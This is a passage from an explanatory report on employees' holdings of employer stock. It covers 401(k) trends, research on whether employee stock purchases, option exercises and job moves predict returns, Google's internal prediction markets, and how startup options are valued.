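The longest series comes from the Employee Benefit Research Institute and the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association. ICI's *401(k) Plan Asset Allocation, Account Balances, and Loan Activity in 2023* (2026) covers 10.6 million people. The fund company Vanguard publishes newer figures for the plans it administers, most recently in *How America Saves* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Auto-enrollment, retirement plan adoption rates hit new highs in 2025, says Vanguard* provides another Vanguard figure, for 2016.

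| End of year | Employer stock as a share of 401(k) assets (ICI) | Members with over 20% of their account in it (Vanguard) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 19% | |
| 2005 | | 18% |
| 2007 | 11% | |
| 2013 | 7% | |
| 2016 | | 6% |
| 2018 | 5% | |
| 2023 | 4.7% | 2% |
| 2025 | | 2% |

ICI warns against reading its annual figures as a trend, because the plans in its database change from year to year. But the decline is far too large for those changes to explain, and it also appears in Vanguard's separate data. If ICI's sample is representative, 401(k) plans still held about $370 billion of employer stock at the end of 2023.

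These averages include many people who can't buy employer stock in their plan. In 2025 a third of Vanguard's members were in plans that offered it, and a fifth of those held any. The 2% with concentrated holdings are therefore about 6% of the people who had the option.

### Why holdings fell

ICI's series fell about fourteen points, eight of them by the end of 2007. By then the right to sell had been in force for only a year, and the phase-in still restricted the sale of most older matched shares, so the 2006 Act's selling rules can't explain much of that early fall.

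They also don't fit the pattern across plans. The right to sell matched shares matters most where the employer contributes stock, but holdings fell by at least as large a proportion where the employer contributes cash and the new right hardly mattered. In 2025 employer stock made up 19% of assets in Vanguard plans where the employer contributed stock and 6% where it contributed cash, according to InvestmentNews. Mitchell and Utkus reported corresponding figures of 53% and 22% from around 2000. The comparison is rough because the two sets of data cover different plans.

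Default funds explain more of the decline in employer stock. A target-date fund is a diversified fund that shifts from stocks to bonds as the saver approaches retirement. These funds grew from 8% of 401(k) assets in 2007 to 42% in 2023, according to ICI. Many plans now enroll employees automatically and put their savings in such a fund unless they object. In 2025, 61% of Vanguard's plans enrolled people automatically, up from 10% in 2006. Among members with less than two years at their company, 87% held only one target-date fund. ICI's figures by age also fit this explanation, since employer stock was 1.1% of assets for people in their twenties and 5.7% for people in their fifties.

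By a rough estimate, dilution from the growth of target-date funds accounts for about two fifths of the decline in employer stock's share of assets since 2007. Ordinary stock funds also lost share to target-date funds, falling from 48% of assets in 2007 to 37% in 2023. If employer stock had shrunk at the same rate, it would have dropped from 11% to about 8.5%, but it dropped to 4.7%. The rest of the decline must come from something that affected employer stock in particular, such as companies no longer making matching contributions in it.

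The 2006 Act probably reduced holdings of employer stock more by changing what happens to employees who take no action than by giving employees a right to sell. It encouraged automatic enrollment, and regulations under it gave employers legal protection when they used target-date funds as the default.

The effect of the fear of lawsuits is harder to measure. Choi and colleagues note that many companies voluntarily relaxed their selling restrictions after Enron, probably because of bad publicity and the risk of being sued. That fits the timing of the early decline. But not many employers seem to have dropped their stock from their plans' menus. Around 1998, about 10% of companies offered it, in plans covering 35% of members. Vanguard's figures for 2025 are 8% and 33%. If lawsuits had an effect, it was more likely on matching contributions and on how hard companies promoted the stock. Holdings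 also didn't recover after 2014, when the suits became easier to defeat, although employers may be as slow to change a plan as employees are.

Changes in what employees chose probably played the smallest part, at least among people already in a plan. Only 5% of Vanguard's members who managed their own accounts traded at all in 2025. Much of the change came from turnover, as people with old holdings left and new employees started in a default fund.

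### Employee equity outside these rules

The 10% limit, the selling rights and the fiduciary duties apply to retirement plans and don't normally cover stock options, share grants, or shares that employees buy through an ESPP. Gale noted in 2005 that nobody was proposing to ban employees from holding employer stock outside their 401(k) or to stop companies from paying them in it. Securities law still protects these employees against fraud, but no fiduciary has a duty to check whether they hold too much.

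The exceptions in the 2006 Act matter most for employees with few other ways to sell. In 1994 United Airlines employees accepted large pay cuts in return for shares in an employee stock ownership plan, which they could not diversify. In the discussion of Choi and colleagues' paper, the economist Robert Gordon recalled that they lost everything after the attacks of September 2001. The Act would probably not have helped them, because it exempts such stand-alone plans. Employees of a private company who receive options or share grants lack even the older rights to diversify at 55 and 60.

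## Employee stock purchase plans and what ordinary employees know

Employees whose company has an employee stock purchase plan decide every few months whether to put part of their pay into its stock. Companies where employees buy heavily have later done better in the stock market, which suggests that optimistic employees sometimes know something about their company's prospects.

*Learning from Coworkers* (Ouimet and Tate, 2017) describes a typical plan, in which the employee chooses to have between 1% and 15% of pay withheld. On a set date, the plan uses the money to buy shares at up to 15% below the market price. Many plans also have a lookback, which applies the discount to the lower of the share prices at the start and end of the withholding period. With a 15% discount, an employee whose company's shares rise from $100 to $120 over the period pays $85 for a share worth $120. If the shares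 fall to $80, she pays $68. Either way, she makes a profit if she sells immediately, as most plans allow.

### Heavy buying and later returns

Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, ranked companies by how much stock employees bought through employee stock purchase plans. Companies in the top quarter outperformed those in the bottom quarter by 10% in the year after purchase.

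An earlier version of the study, *Do non-executive employees have information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2010), used the annual reports of 411 large and medium-sized US companies with ESPPs from 2002 to 2007. Each June, Babenko and Sen sorted the companies into four equal groups by the fraction of the company's shares bought through the plan. They compared returns over the next twelve months with a benchmark that accounted for market movements, company size and the ratio of share price to book value. The group with the heaviest buying beat the benchmark by 0.70% a month, while the group with the lightest buying roughly matched it, trailing by 0.05%. The gap between the two groups was about 9% a year.

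The link was stronger at smaller companies, companies that few analysts followed, and companies where analysts disagreed about future earnings. These are the companies where employees should have the largest advantage over outside investors. Heavy buying by employees also preceded faster sales growth, more innovation and fewer breaks in runs of rising earnings, so they may have known how the business was doing.

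Babenko and Sen tested several other explanations. If top managers' purchases drove the result, it should have appeared in plans that mainly serve managers, but it appeared only in those open to nearly all employees. If owning stock made people work harder, a company's expected level of buying should also have predicted returns, but only unusual buying did.

A harder objection is that companies with heavy employee buying may differ from other companies. Those in the top quarter were smaller, had higher prices relative to book value and moved more with the market, so the result depends on how well the adjustment handles such stocks. Lasting differences between companies also explained about 80% of the variation in buying. Babenko and Sen found a significant effect where buying varied a lot over time and none where it was stable, as one would expect if employees were responding to news. But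 the two estimates are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

The 2010 version covered only six years of returns. NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs* describes a later version that followed 460 companies for ten years. Companies with above-median employee buying outperformed the rest by 6% to 8% a year, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

### Option exercises, job moves and employer reviews

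Employees also reveal something about their expectations by when they exercise their stock options. Exercising early means giving up the chance to see where the price goes, so an employee who expects good news has a reason to wait. Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied the exercise decisions of more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. After adjusting for other influences on exercise, they found that returns over the next six months were 10% higher when few employees exercised than when many did. Junior employees' decisions were at least as informative as those of senior employees.

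Seven companies are a small sample, however many employees they have, because colleagues who exercise their options in the same month are all betting on the same share price. Huddart and Lang also didn't show what the employees knew, and it would be surprising if junior staff knew as much as their managers. But Babenko and Sen, who studied a larger set of companies, also found that returns were lower after employees had exercised more options.

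Employees can act on what they know by leaving or staying, without trading stock. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, collected the LinkedIn CVs of over a million people who had worked at large US companies between 1985 and 2016. For each company and month, they calculated net departures, the number of people who left minus the number who joined, as a share of the workforce. The quarter of companies with the lowest net departures outperformed the quarter with the highest by 0.42% the following month, or about 5% a year. Among companies that had listed within the past three years, the gap was about 1.1% a month. A Korean study, *Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market*, found a similar relationship.

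Engineers, scientists and middle managers accounted for most of the effect. High net departures preceded rising costs but not falling revenue, so these employees may have seen production problems before investors did. The departures could also have been layoffs by executives who foresaw trouble, but Agrawal and colleagues found that executives' own share trades did not fit this explanation. They also surveyed people in the sample, and the roughly 400 who replied said that the employer's prospects had strongly influenced their decisions to join or leave. These findings do not show that employees invest well, since someone can leave a troubled company and keep its shares.

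Reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously, measure opinion more directly. Sheng studied reviews from 2012 to 2016, according to a summary by CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts. Buying shares in companies whose employees had become unusually positive about the outlook, and betting against those with the opposite trend, would have earned 0.61% to 0.71% a month beyond the normal reward for risk. *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that companies with improving ratings outperformed those with declining ones. The effect came mostly from current employees and their views of senior management and career opportunities, while ratings of work-life balance did not predict returns.

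However, Lou (2022), in *Two Essays on Firm Value and Hedge Funds' Activism Impact*, also used Glassdoor data and found that companies with declining satisfaction did better, so the evidence on changes in satisfaction is unsettled. Employees' forecasts may be more useful than their satisfaction, especially when the forecasts are gloomy. Huang, Li and Markov (2019), in *What Do Employees Know?*, found that employees' average outlook predicted bad news more strongly than good news.

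In *Employee sentiment and stock returns*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) built an index of employee sentiment for the whole market and found that high readings preceded low market returns. Employees at one company may be right to be more hopeful than employees elsewhere, even when employees in general are too hopeful. But someone who feels confident about their company during a boom can't easily tell how much of that confidence comes from the boom.

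### Individual trades in Norway

Averages over a whole workforce can't show whether individual employees profit from what they know. Hvide and Nielsen (2021), in *Flying below the radar*, tested this using Norwegian records that link people's share trades to their employer and job. They focused on executives ranked just below those who must by law report their trades.

Shares that these executives bought in their own companies between 1998 and 2014 returned 1.95% above the safe interest rate over the next month, compared with 1.43% for similar companies' shares. Other comparisons gave larger gaps, and the published version (2026) puts the advantage at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The executives did worse than the market when they bought other companies' shares, so they weren't simply good investors. Ordinary employees also gained from buying their employer's stock, though less than the executives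 over the first month.

Trading on important unpublished information is illegal for employees of any rank. Hvide and Nielsen conclude that some of these executives probably did so. Some of the best evidence that employees are informed may therefore come from trades that a law-abiding employee couldn't make.

Knowing an industry well doesn't give the same advantage. In *Do Individual Investors Have Asymmetric Information Based on Work Experience?*, Døskeland and Hvide studied Norwegians who bought shares in their own industry, excluding current and former employers. An example would be an oil worker buying stock in a rival oil company. People who worked in industries with listed companies held an average of 11% of their portfolios in their own industry, about seven percentage points more than its weight in the market.

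In the month after purchase, the shares these investors bought in their own industry returned 1.28 percentage points less than shares of similarly sized and valued companies in other industries. Investors with at least 16 years of education did no better, and neither did those who lived near the company's headquarters. Døskeland and Hvide think overconfidence is the most likely reason, although they admit that existing theories of overconfidence don't explain why the returns were worse than average.

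Alpha Architect's *Insider trading by executives below the top* reports that the executives who profited from employer stock did badly when they bought other companies in their industry. An oil executive may feel equally expert about her employer and its rival, but such executives profit on average only from their employer's shares, so feeling well informed is weak evidence of having useful information.

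### How learning about pay could justify a large holding

Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, whose explanation of loyalty-like behavior appeared earlier, built a mathematical model in which an employee rationally holds a lot of employer stock. She receives a fixed salary and can earn a bonus by working harder. Write c for the company's good or bad luck, which changes the payoff of its stock one for one. The bonus changes by

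b·c + e

where b measures how closely the bonus follows the company's fortunes and e is luck that affects only her.

The employee first decides whether to spend her limited time and attention on predicting her bonus or the stock market. Learning about the bonus is attractive because it is a large part of her income, and because she can then decide whether the extra work is worthwhile. But the bonus depends on c, so by learning about it she also learns something about the stock.

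Next she chooses her investments. If she decides to work for the bonus, the amount of employer stock she wants is

R/(aV) − C/V

R is the stock's expected return above the safe interest rate, a is the employee's dislike of risk, and V is the variance that remains after she has used what she knows. C is the remaining covariance between her bonus and the stock, which measures how much they still move together. The subtraction reflects the usual advice to hold less employer stock when pay depends on the company. Learning reduces both V and C. If V falls by half, R/(aV) doubles, but the subtracted term changes much less because C also falls.

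In Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's numerical example, b is 0.8 and the employee can learn enough to remove 40% of the bonus's volatility by their description, or 33% by their formula. That learning cuts the stock's remaining variance by just over half and raises employer stock from 28% to 57% of her risky investments. If b is only 0.4, she does better by learning about the market instead, and the extra holding disappears. The model therefore predicts large holdings where pay closely follows the share price.

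The example depends on a generous assumption about R. It assumes that a $1 share pays an average of 18 cents more than a safe investment, while the market pays only 8 cents more. All of the stock's risk in the model is idiosyncratic, and investors normally earn nothing extra for bearing such risk. If R were zero, the first term would be zero no matter how much she learned, and on average she would want to bet against her employer's stock to protect her income.

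Learning would still help her decide when to buy. After good news R would be positive and she would buy. If she can't bet against the stock, she would hold none after bad news, so her average holding would be positive. This is a reason for employees to adjust their holdings as they learn more, but not to keep half a retirement account in employer stock for decades.

### How large an advantage employees would need

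Someone with a quarter of their wealth in employer stock needs it to beat the market by 4.9 percentage points a year, according to the formula in the first section. If learning halved the stock's idiosyncratic variance, the requirement would also halve, to about 2.4 points.

In *The Costs of Owning Employer Stocks*, Lee, Liu and Zhu (2008) found that employer stock made up an average of 47% of the share portfolios of employees at listed companies in Taiwan. They estimated that these employees earned 4.89% a year less than they could have for the same risk. To make up the difference, the employees would have needed to know enough to beat the market by about five percentage points every year.

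The ESPP results come close to that for some employees. In Babenko and Sen's 2010 figures, the quarter of companies where employees bought most heavily beat the average of all four groups by about 0.38% a month, or 4.5% a year. That advantage would justify holding about 23% of one's wealth in employer stock for a year. The Norwegian executives gained about 2.5% over six months, according to Alpha Architect, which would justify holding about 26% for that period. Both calculations use the first section's stock volatility of 36% and moderate risk aversion and ignore the employee's job, so they give an upper limit for a typical employee with typical information.

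Few employees could use the ESPP result in this way, because it describes the combined purchases of thousands of people. Suppose that knowledge of the company's prospects explains only 1% of the variation in individual employees' purchases, and personal matters such as a new baby or a car repair explain the other 99%. Across 1,000 employees, the personal matters largely cancel out, and knowledge explains about 91% of the variation in their average purchase. An investor who saw the average would learn a lot about the company's prospects, but an employee could predict almost nothing from their own enthusiasm.

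The averaging works less well if colleagues copy one another, and Ouimet and Tate found that they do in data on more than 500 US companies. An employee was 1.5 percentage points more likely to join the ESPP when participation among colleagues in the same metropolitan area was ten points higher.

### Why 401(k) choices don't predict returns

The tests described earlier found no link between 401(k) contributions and later returns. They could not rule out an advantage of up to about four percentage points a year, but that is well below the 10% gap Babenko and Sen found for ESPPs. The table compares the decisions behind these results.

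| Decision | When employees make it | Price | Later returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401(k) contributions to employer stock | Often once, on joining | Market price | No detectable link |
| ESPP purchases (Babenko and Sen) | At each enrollment period | Usually 15% discount | Higher after heavy buying |
| Option exercises (Huddart and Lang) | Whenever they choose, once the option allows | Price fixed in advance | Lower after many exercises |
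| Personal purchases of employer stock (Hvide and Nielsen) | Whenever they choose | Mostly market price | Higher after purchases |
| Personal purchases in own industry (Døskeland and Hvide) | Whenever they choose | Market price | Lower after purchases |

Inertia explains part of the difference, since many 401(k) contributions follow old choices that can't reflect new information. But year-to-year changes in contributions, which should mostly reflect recent decisions, didn't predict returns either.

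The purpose of the money probably matters too. An employee who hears that orders are strong can buy through the ESPP and sell a few months later, but she has less reason to change how she invests for a retirement 25 years away. When employees do change their 401(k) contributions, they often respond to the stock's past returns, which would hide any smaller response to what they know about the company.

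Babenko and Sen suggest that the ESPP discount also helps explain the difference. The discount attracts more buyers, but it gives people with no opinion about the company a reason to buy and sell immediately, so their purchases are a weak guide to its prospects. An employee who must hold the shares for some months needs a view of where the price is going, and purchases did predict returns better in plans that restricted resale.

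The Norwegian evidence also suggests that purchases can be informative without a discount. Hvide and Nielsen's results became stronger when they removed purchases made on days 100 or more executives of the same company bought its shares. Most of those purchases probably came from company stock programs, which often offered a discount. The remaining purchases, made on dates the executives chose themselves, were more informative.

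ESPP purchases predict returns and 401(k) contributions don't, most likely because employees have modest knowledge that soon goes out of date, and they use it when they make a new decision about the near future. Averaging can't explain the difference, because researchers averaged over many employees in both cases. Large 401(k) balances in employer stock mostly come from old choices, defaults and past price rises, so the ESPP evidence does little to justify them.

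### Employees who turn down the discount

Many employees make the opposite mistake and buy too little discounted stock. In *Money Left on the Table*, Babenko and Sen (2014) studied plans that let employees buy stock at a discount and resell it immediately for a sure profit. The average employee could gain $3,079 a year, but only 30% took part. Ouimet and Tate found a higher participation rate, 43%, partly because their data covered only employees who received some form of stock compensation.

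The profit is large for the time involved. With a 15% discount, an employee who sells her shares as soon as she receives them earns 17.6% before tax. If her employer withholds the money evenly from her pay over six months, she goes without each dollar for only three months on average.

Some employees have a good reason not to join an ESPP, because they need all their pay to cover their bills. Babenko and Sen found that employees with less financial slack were less likely to join, but so were those who had less education, were less familiar with stocks, or made more errors in valuing financial securities. This suggests that many didn't understand the offer. It also complicates the evidence on returns, since a company may have low ESPP purchases because its employees find the plan confusing, not because they expect the stock to do badly.

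Inertia can lead the same employee to hold too much employer stock and to miss the ESPP discount. If she never fills in a form, she keeps the employer stock she receives as a 401(k) match and never joins the ESPP. She would do better to sell the matched shares, join the ESPP and sell each purchase as soon as the plan allows. She would then collect the discount while holding almost no employer stock.

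## Google's internal prediction markets

Employees' purchases of employer stock measure their expectations only indirectly, because purchases also depend on discounts, spare cash and inertia. At Google, researchers could measure employees' forecasts directly. From 2005 to 2011, the company ran prediction markets in which employees bet on whether it would meet its goals. Their bets were too optimistic on average but still highly informative about the outcomes.

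### How the markets worked

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if a stated event happens. A group of Google employees started the company's markets in April 2005, using a play currency called Goobles. Each market was based on a question with two to five possible answers, such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter. Each answer had its own contract, worth one Gooble if the answer proved right and nothing otherwise. Employees received the same number of Goobles each quarter. At the end of the quarter, Google converted their Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes from a $10,000 budget.

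Employees set the prices by trading with one another. Someone who thinks a product has a 60% chance of launching on time expects to gain by buying the contract at 0.46 and to lose by buying it at 0.70. The price therefore settles at roughly the average of traders' opinions and can be read as a probability. Google explained in a 2005 post, quoted in IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*, that if prices are correct, events priced at 10 cents should happen about 10% of the time.

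*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008; often cited as 2009, the year of its conference abstract) analyzed Google's markets up to September 2007. By then, 1,463 employees had made 70,706 trades in 270 markets. About a third of the markets were for fun, such as one on the reviews of a *Star Wars* film. Most of the others covered demand for Google's products, project deadlines, product quality and outside news. In 157 markets, the researchers could tell which answer would be best for Google.

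### Measuring optimism from prices

Suppose a contract pays one Gooble if a project launches by the end of the quarter, and it trades at 0.46. A late launch doesn't show that the buyers judged badly, because they were paying for a 46% chance. Researchers need many such contracts to tell whether traders are too optimistic. If 50 unrelated projects each had a 46% chance of launching on time, about 23 would, and the probability of 10 or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. If only 10 launched on time, the traders were almost certainly too optimistic, by 26 percentage points on average.

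Cowgill and colleagues found that in markets with two possible outcomes, traders priced the better outcome for Google at 46% on average, but it happened 20% of the time. Traders priced the worse outcome at 56%, and it happened 79% of the time. (The prices add up to more than 100% because traders preferred buying contracts to selling them.) Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time. If the goals in these markets followed that advice, traders expected more failures than the target implied, but still far too few.

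Markets with five answers, mostly about quantities such as user numbers, showed little optimism. Traders gave the best outcome a 24% chance, and it happened 27% of the time. Their main mistake was overpricing the middle outcome. Across all 157 markets, they overpriced the best outcome by about 10 percentage points.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, combined the Google data with data from Ford and a conglomerate they call Firm X. Their 2013 draft identifies the conglomerate as Koch Industries and breaks down Google's bias by topic.

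| Topic | Markets | Pricing of the best outcome for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Completing projects on time | 38 | 24 points too high |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points too high, but could be chance |
| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 points too high, but could be chance |
| Outside news that affects Google | 42 | 11 points too low |

Employees were most optimistic about deadlines, which they and their colleagues could do something about. About outside events they were too pessimistic.

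Bad luck with Google's projects in these years wouldn't explain why the bias varied from day to day and from one employee to another. Cowgill and colleagues doubt that bad luck caused the bias because Google's share price more than tripled over the period and rose most in 2005, when the bias was largest. This is weaker evidence, since a company can prosper while its projects run late.

### Days when the share price rose

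Traders were more optimistic when Google's share price had just gone up. Cowgill and colleagues estimated that the bias was 4.4 points larger after the shares gained 2% in a day, an ordinary good day at the time. The later study's estimate was 3 to 4 points. The effect disappeared within two days.

A comparison of each price with the eventual outcome showed that contracts bought on good days for Google's stock didn't pay off often enough to justify their higher prices. News that raised both the share price and a project's real chance of success therefore can't fully explain why traders paid more.

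In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to mood. When Google surveyed its employees in September 2006, those who answered just after a rise in the share price were slightly more satisfied with their jobs, especially if they had received large grants of stock and options. The survey lasted only three weeks, and employees with large grants may differ in other ways, so owning the stock may not have caused the difference. Despite the better mood, employees gave lower scores to job candidates and to colleagues' ideas on days when the shares rose. The effect lasts a day or two, so it differs from extrapolation, in which employees respond to years of returns.

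### Which employees were optimistic

Newly hired employees took the optimistic side more often, but the difference was small. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimate implies that if two employees hired a year apart traded with each other in a market with two answers, the newer one would take the optimistic side about 52% of the time. Most new employees had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these hires hadn't yet learned that Google's deadlines were goals, not forecasts.

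Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet that the project would succeed. Some may have wanted to impress management, since Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page, but that motive can't explain why optimism rose and fell with the share price. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more profitable trades.

Opinions also spread among employees who sat near each other. Employees were 12% to 20% more likely to be the buyer in a trade if a colleague ten feet away already held the contract. Google moved people to new desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could check whether like-minded employees simply sat together. An employee's trades resembled those of current and past neighbors, but not those of future ones. Traders therefore shared some errors, which averaging their opinions couldn't remove.

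### Why the bias shrank

The overpricing of good outcomes was 21 points in 2005, 3 points in 2006 and 9 points in 2007, though the last two figures are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the decline from 2005 to traders gaining experience and less skilled traders dropping out.

The prices probably became less optimistic largely through selection, as optimists lost their Goobles and stopped playing. Employees who had made many trades were about as optimistic as those who had made few, but employees with a record of profitable trades bet against good outcomes. Only about 36% of the traders active in one quarter traded in the next, and the successful ones were more likely to return. The change in prices therefore doesn't show that Google's workforce became less optimistic.

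### Comparison with experts

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also compared the markets' forecasts with those of experts inside each company. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so large mistakes count heavily.

| Company | Forecasts compared | Source of the expert forecast | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Demand for products | Ranges set by product managers | 27% lower |
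| Ford | Weekly vehicle sales | Company forecaster | 26% lower |
| Koch | Economic figures, several ranges | Ranges set by an expert | 8% lower |
| Koch | Economic figures, one threshold | Threshold set by an expert | 9% lower |

Ford's result is the most impressive because its forecasters were professionals whose predictions guided production. However, the sample was small and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Google had no official forecasts to compare with its markets, so it asked a product manager to divide the possible outcomes into five equally likely ranges. The researchers treated the middle of these ranges as the manager's forecast. The manager may not have put much work into setting the ranges, and traders could see them before betting, so they had the manager's opinion as well as their own.

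The comparison of market and expert forecasts at Google covered only demand, where traders showed no clear optimism. The researchers had no expert forecasts for project deadlines, where the optimistic bias was largest, so we don't know whether the markets predicted delays better than project managers did.

### How a biased forecast can be informative

A forecast is biased if its errors lean in one direction on average. It is uninformative if it doesn't help to distinguish events that will happen from events that won't. A forecast can have either fault without the other, because mean squared error has two parts:

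mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose half of a company's projects are strong, with a 35% chance of finishing on time, and half are weak, with a 5% chance. Employees overestimate each project's chance by 26 percentage points. An outsider knows only that 20% of the projects finish on time, and so estimates a 20% chance for each.

| Forecast | Strong projects | Weak projects | Mean squared error |
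|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 61% | 31% | 0.205 |
| Outsider | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Employees, minus 26 points | 35% | 5% | 0.138 |

The employees' forecasts are less accurate than the outsider's, but only the employees can tell the manager which projects are in trouble. If the manager knows the size of their bias, subtracting it gives a forecast more accurate than either. Even without knowing it, the manager can still use the employees' ranking of the projects.

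Prices in Google's markets were generally accurate. On the line that Cowgill and colleagues fitted to all the trades, contracts priced at 10% paid off about 13% of the time, and contracts priced at 90% paid off about 78% of the time. Pooling all the contracts hides the traders' optimism, because when traders overprice a good outcome they usually underprice the bad one, and the two errors cancel.

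Even optimistic traders could recognize a failing project. For six quarters in a row, Google had missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders bet heavily that it would miss again. A senior executive joked to employees about the "lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the job and filled it the next quarter.

### What carries over to employer stock

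Prizes were only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, so some employees may have bet carelessly or for fun. People might be more careful with their savings, although evidence from 401(k) plans gives little reason to think so. People may also use more inside knowledge when they can win real money. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, authorities charged a Google engineer in May 2026 after he allegedly did this on outside prediction markets.

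The traders were also volunteers. Of the 6,425 employees with an account, fewer than a quarter ever traded. Those who did were more often programmers, had worked at Google longer than average, and were more likely to belong to its email lists on investing and poker. Newer employees were more optimistic, so prices may have understated the optimism of the whole workforce. Prices also mostly reflect the views of people who trade a lot, and one employee's trading program was involved in about half of all trades.

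The biggest difficulty is that employees can be too optimistic about projects without being too optimistic about the share price. They can expect a product in June that arrives in September and still be right that the company is worth more than investors think. If investors already expect delays, a late launch won't lower the price. Employees who bought Google stock in April 2005 more than tripled their money by September 2007, even if they were wrong about deadlines.

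Google also chose not to run markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because the forecasts could have become inside information. The closest subject the markets did cover was demand for Google's products, where the bias was small and could have been due to chance. The markets are therefore good evidence that employees overestimated how quickly they and their colleagues would finish their work, but weak evidence that they overvalued the company.

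The markets at Koch and Ford add little evidence about employees' optimism. Koch's markets showed almost no bias, but nearly all of them concerned outside events such as commodity prices. Ford's employees overestimated how much focus groups would like new car features. However, that data covered only two weeks, and betting on the optimistic outcome always meant buying, so the high prices may only reflect a preference for buying over selling.

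### Later company markets

Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that the economist Robin Hanson, who built an early company prediction market in 1990, objected that whether these markets "worked" depends on what the word means, since the companies discontinued them. Google's market closed in 2011, but not because its forecasts were poor. According to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), its creators had hoped to open it to the public but couldn't get regulators' approval.

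Dan Schwarz, then a Google engineer, launched a second internal market, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet on it, roughly ten times as many as in the first study. Schwarz writes that he found the same optimism bias in Gleangen, though he gives no figures. This suggests that the bias wasn't limited to a young company in 2005 or to the people who traded then.

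In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on the progress of Google's language models and their use in its products. Schwarz later concluded that executives would have learned more from forecasts about competitors such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic announced its own internal market, aimed at decision-makers, in 2024, but Schwarz's article appeared too early to report results. Meta's employees were testing a prediction-market app in November 2026, but as a product and without real money, according to TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026).

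Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a prediction market after it predicted problems with a project. They suggest managers may have wanted to avoid blame or keep bad news from spreading among employees. A company may also benefit from optimistic employees, who may work harder and accept stock options in place of some salary.

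## Startup stock options and how employees value them

A company can gain from its employees' optimism if they accept stock options in place of salary. Startups, young private companies often funded by venture capital, rely on this more than most employers. *Stock Options of Adhesion* (Cable, 2025) cites figures from Carta, which keeps share records for startups, showing that more than 90% of junior and mid-level employees received equity and that in 2023 a startup's first employee received 1% of the company on average and its tenth 0.17%. These employees have no share price to look up, so they can misjudge the value of their equity by far more than employees of a listed company can.

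### Why the wait matters

A startup employee typically earns the right to exercise a quarter of her options after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years. Tax rules effectively require the exercise price to be at least the shares' fair value on the day of the grant, so she profits only if the company becomes more valuable. If she leaves, she usually has 90 days to exercise the options or lose them. To exercise them, she must pay the exercise price, and sometimes tax on a paper gain, for shares she may be unable to sell.

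Traditionally, nobody at a startup cashed out until the company went public or was acquired. According to *Unicorn Stock Options* (Alon-Beck, 2019), that used to take about four years from founding, but by 2019 it took eleven. Some companies, including the large AI companies, now let employees sell earlier through tender offers, but employees can't count on these offers. Trading through Carta fell from $7.4 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2022.

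A long wait greatly reduces what startup stock is worth to an employee because startups are so volatile. Researchers often assume a yearly volatility of about 90%, compared with 36% for the single stock in the first section. That section's method implies that an employee with a tenth of her wealth in such a company should value its stock at about two thirds of its fair value if she must hold it for four years, and at less than a third if she must hold it for eleven.

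### What a headline valuation measures

News reports often give a startup's "post-money" valuation, which is the price per share in the latest financing multiplied by the total number of shares. This works for a listed company with one class of stock. But *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) reports that billion-dollar startups have an average of eight classes. Investors usually buy convertible preferred shares, which let them choose between getting their money back first and converting to common shares. Employees own common shares, or options on them, and are paid last.

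An earlier version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), gives the example of the payments company Square. In October 2014, Square sold preferred shares at $15.46. Multiplying that price by 388 million shares and options, including options not yet granted, gave a valuation of $6 billion. The contract promised the new investors at least $15.46 a share if Square was sold and $18.56 if it listed on the stock market. When Square listed at $9 a year later, these investors received an extra $93 million of shares, which covered the full difference between $9 and $18.56.

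Around the time of that financing, Square gave employees options with an exercise price of $9.11. Many startup employees estimate an option's value by subtracting the exercise price from the latest share price, which here gives more than $6. Gornall and Strebulaev's model gives $2.85. Exercising these options at the $9 listing price would have lost money, but Square's shares traded above $200 by the end of 2020, so employees who had kept their options gained far more than either estimate. A fair value averages very different possible outcomes, so one company's later success or failure can't show that it was wrong.

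### An example of investor preferences

Suppose investors pay $50 million for 10% of a company, with the right to get their money back first if it is sold. The headline valuation is $500 million, and an employee with 0.1% of the shares counts on $500,000. The company later sells for $100 million. Converting their shares would give the investors 10% of the price, or $10 million, so they take their $50 million back instead. That leaves $50 million for the other 90% of the shares. The employee owns one nine-hundredth of those, so she receives about $56,000.

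The table shows her payout at other sale prices. In the last column, she has options instead of shares and must pay $175,000 to exercise them all. This exercise price is 35% of the headline price, about what the valuation firm eShares (now Carta) considered typical for common stock after a company's third major financing round.

| Sale price | 0.1% of the price | Payout on her shares | Profit on her options |
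|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $56,000 | $0 |
| $250 million | $250,000 | $222,000 | $47,000 |
| $500 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $325,000 |
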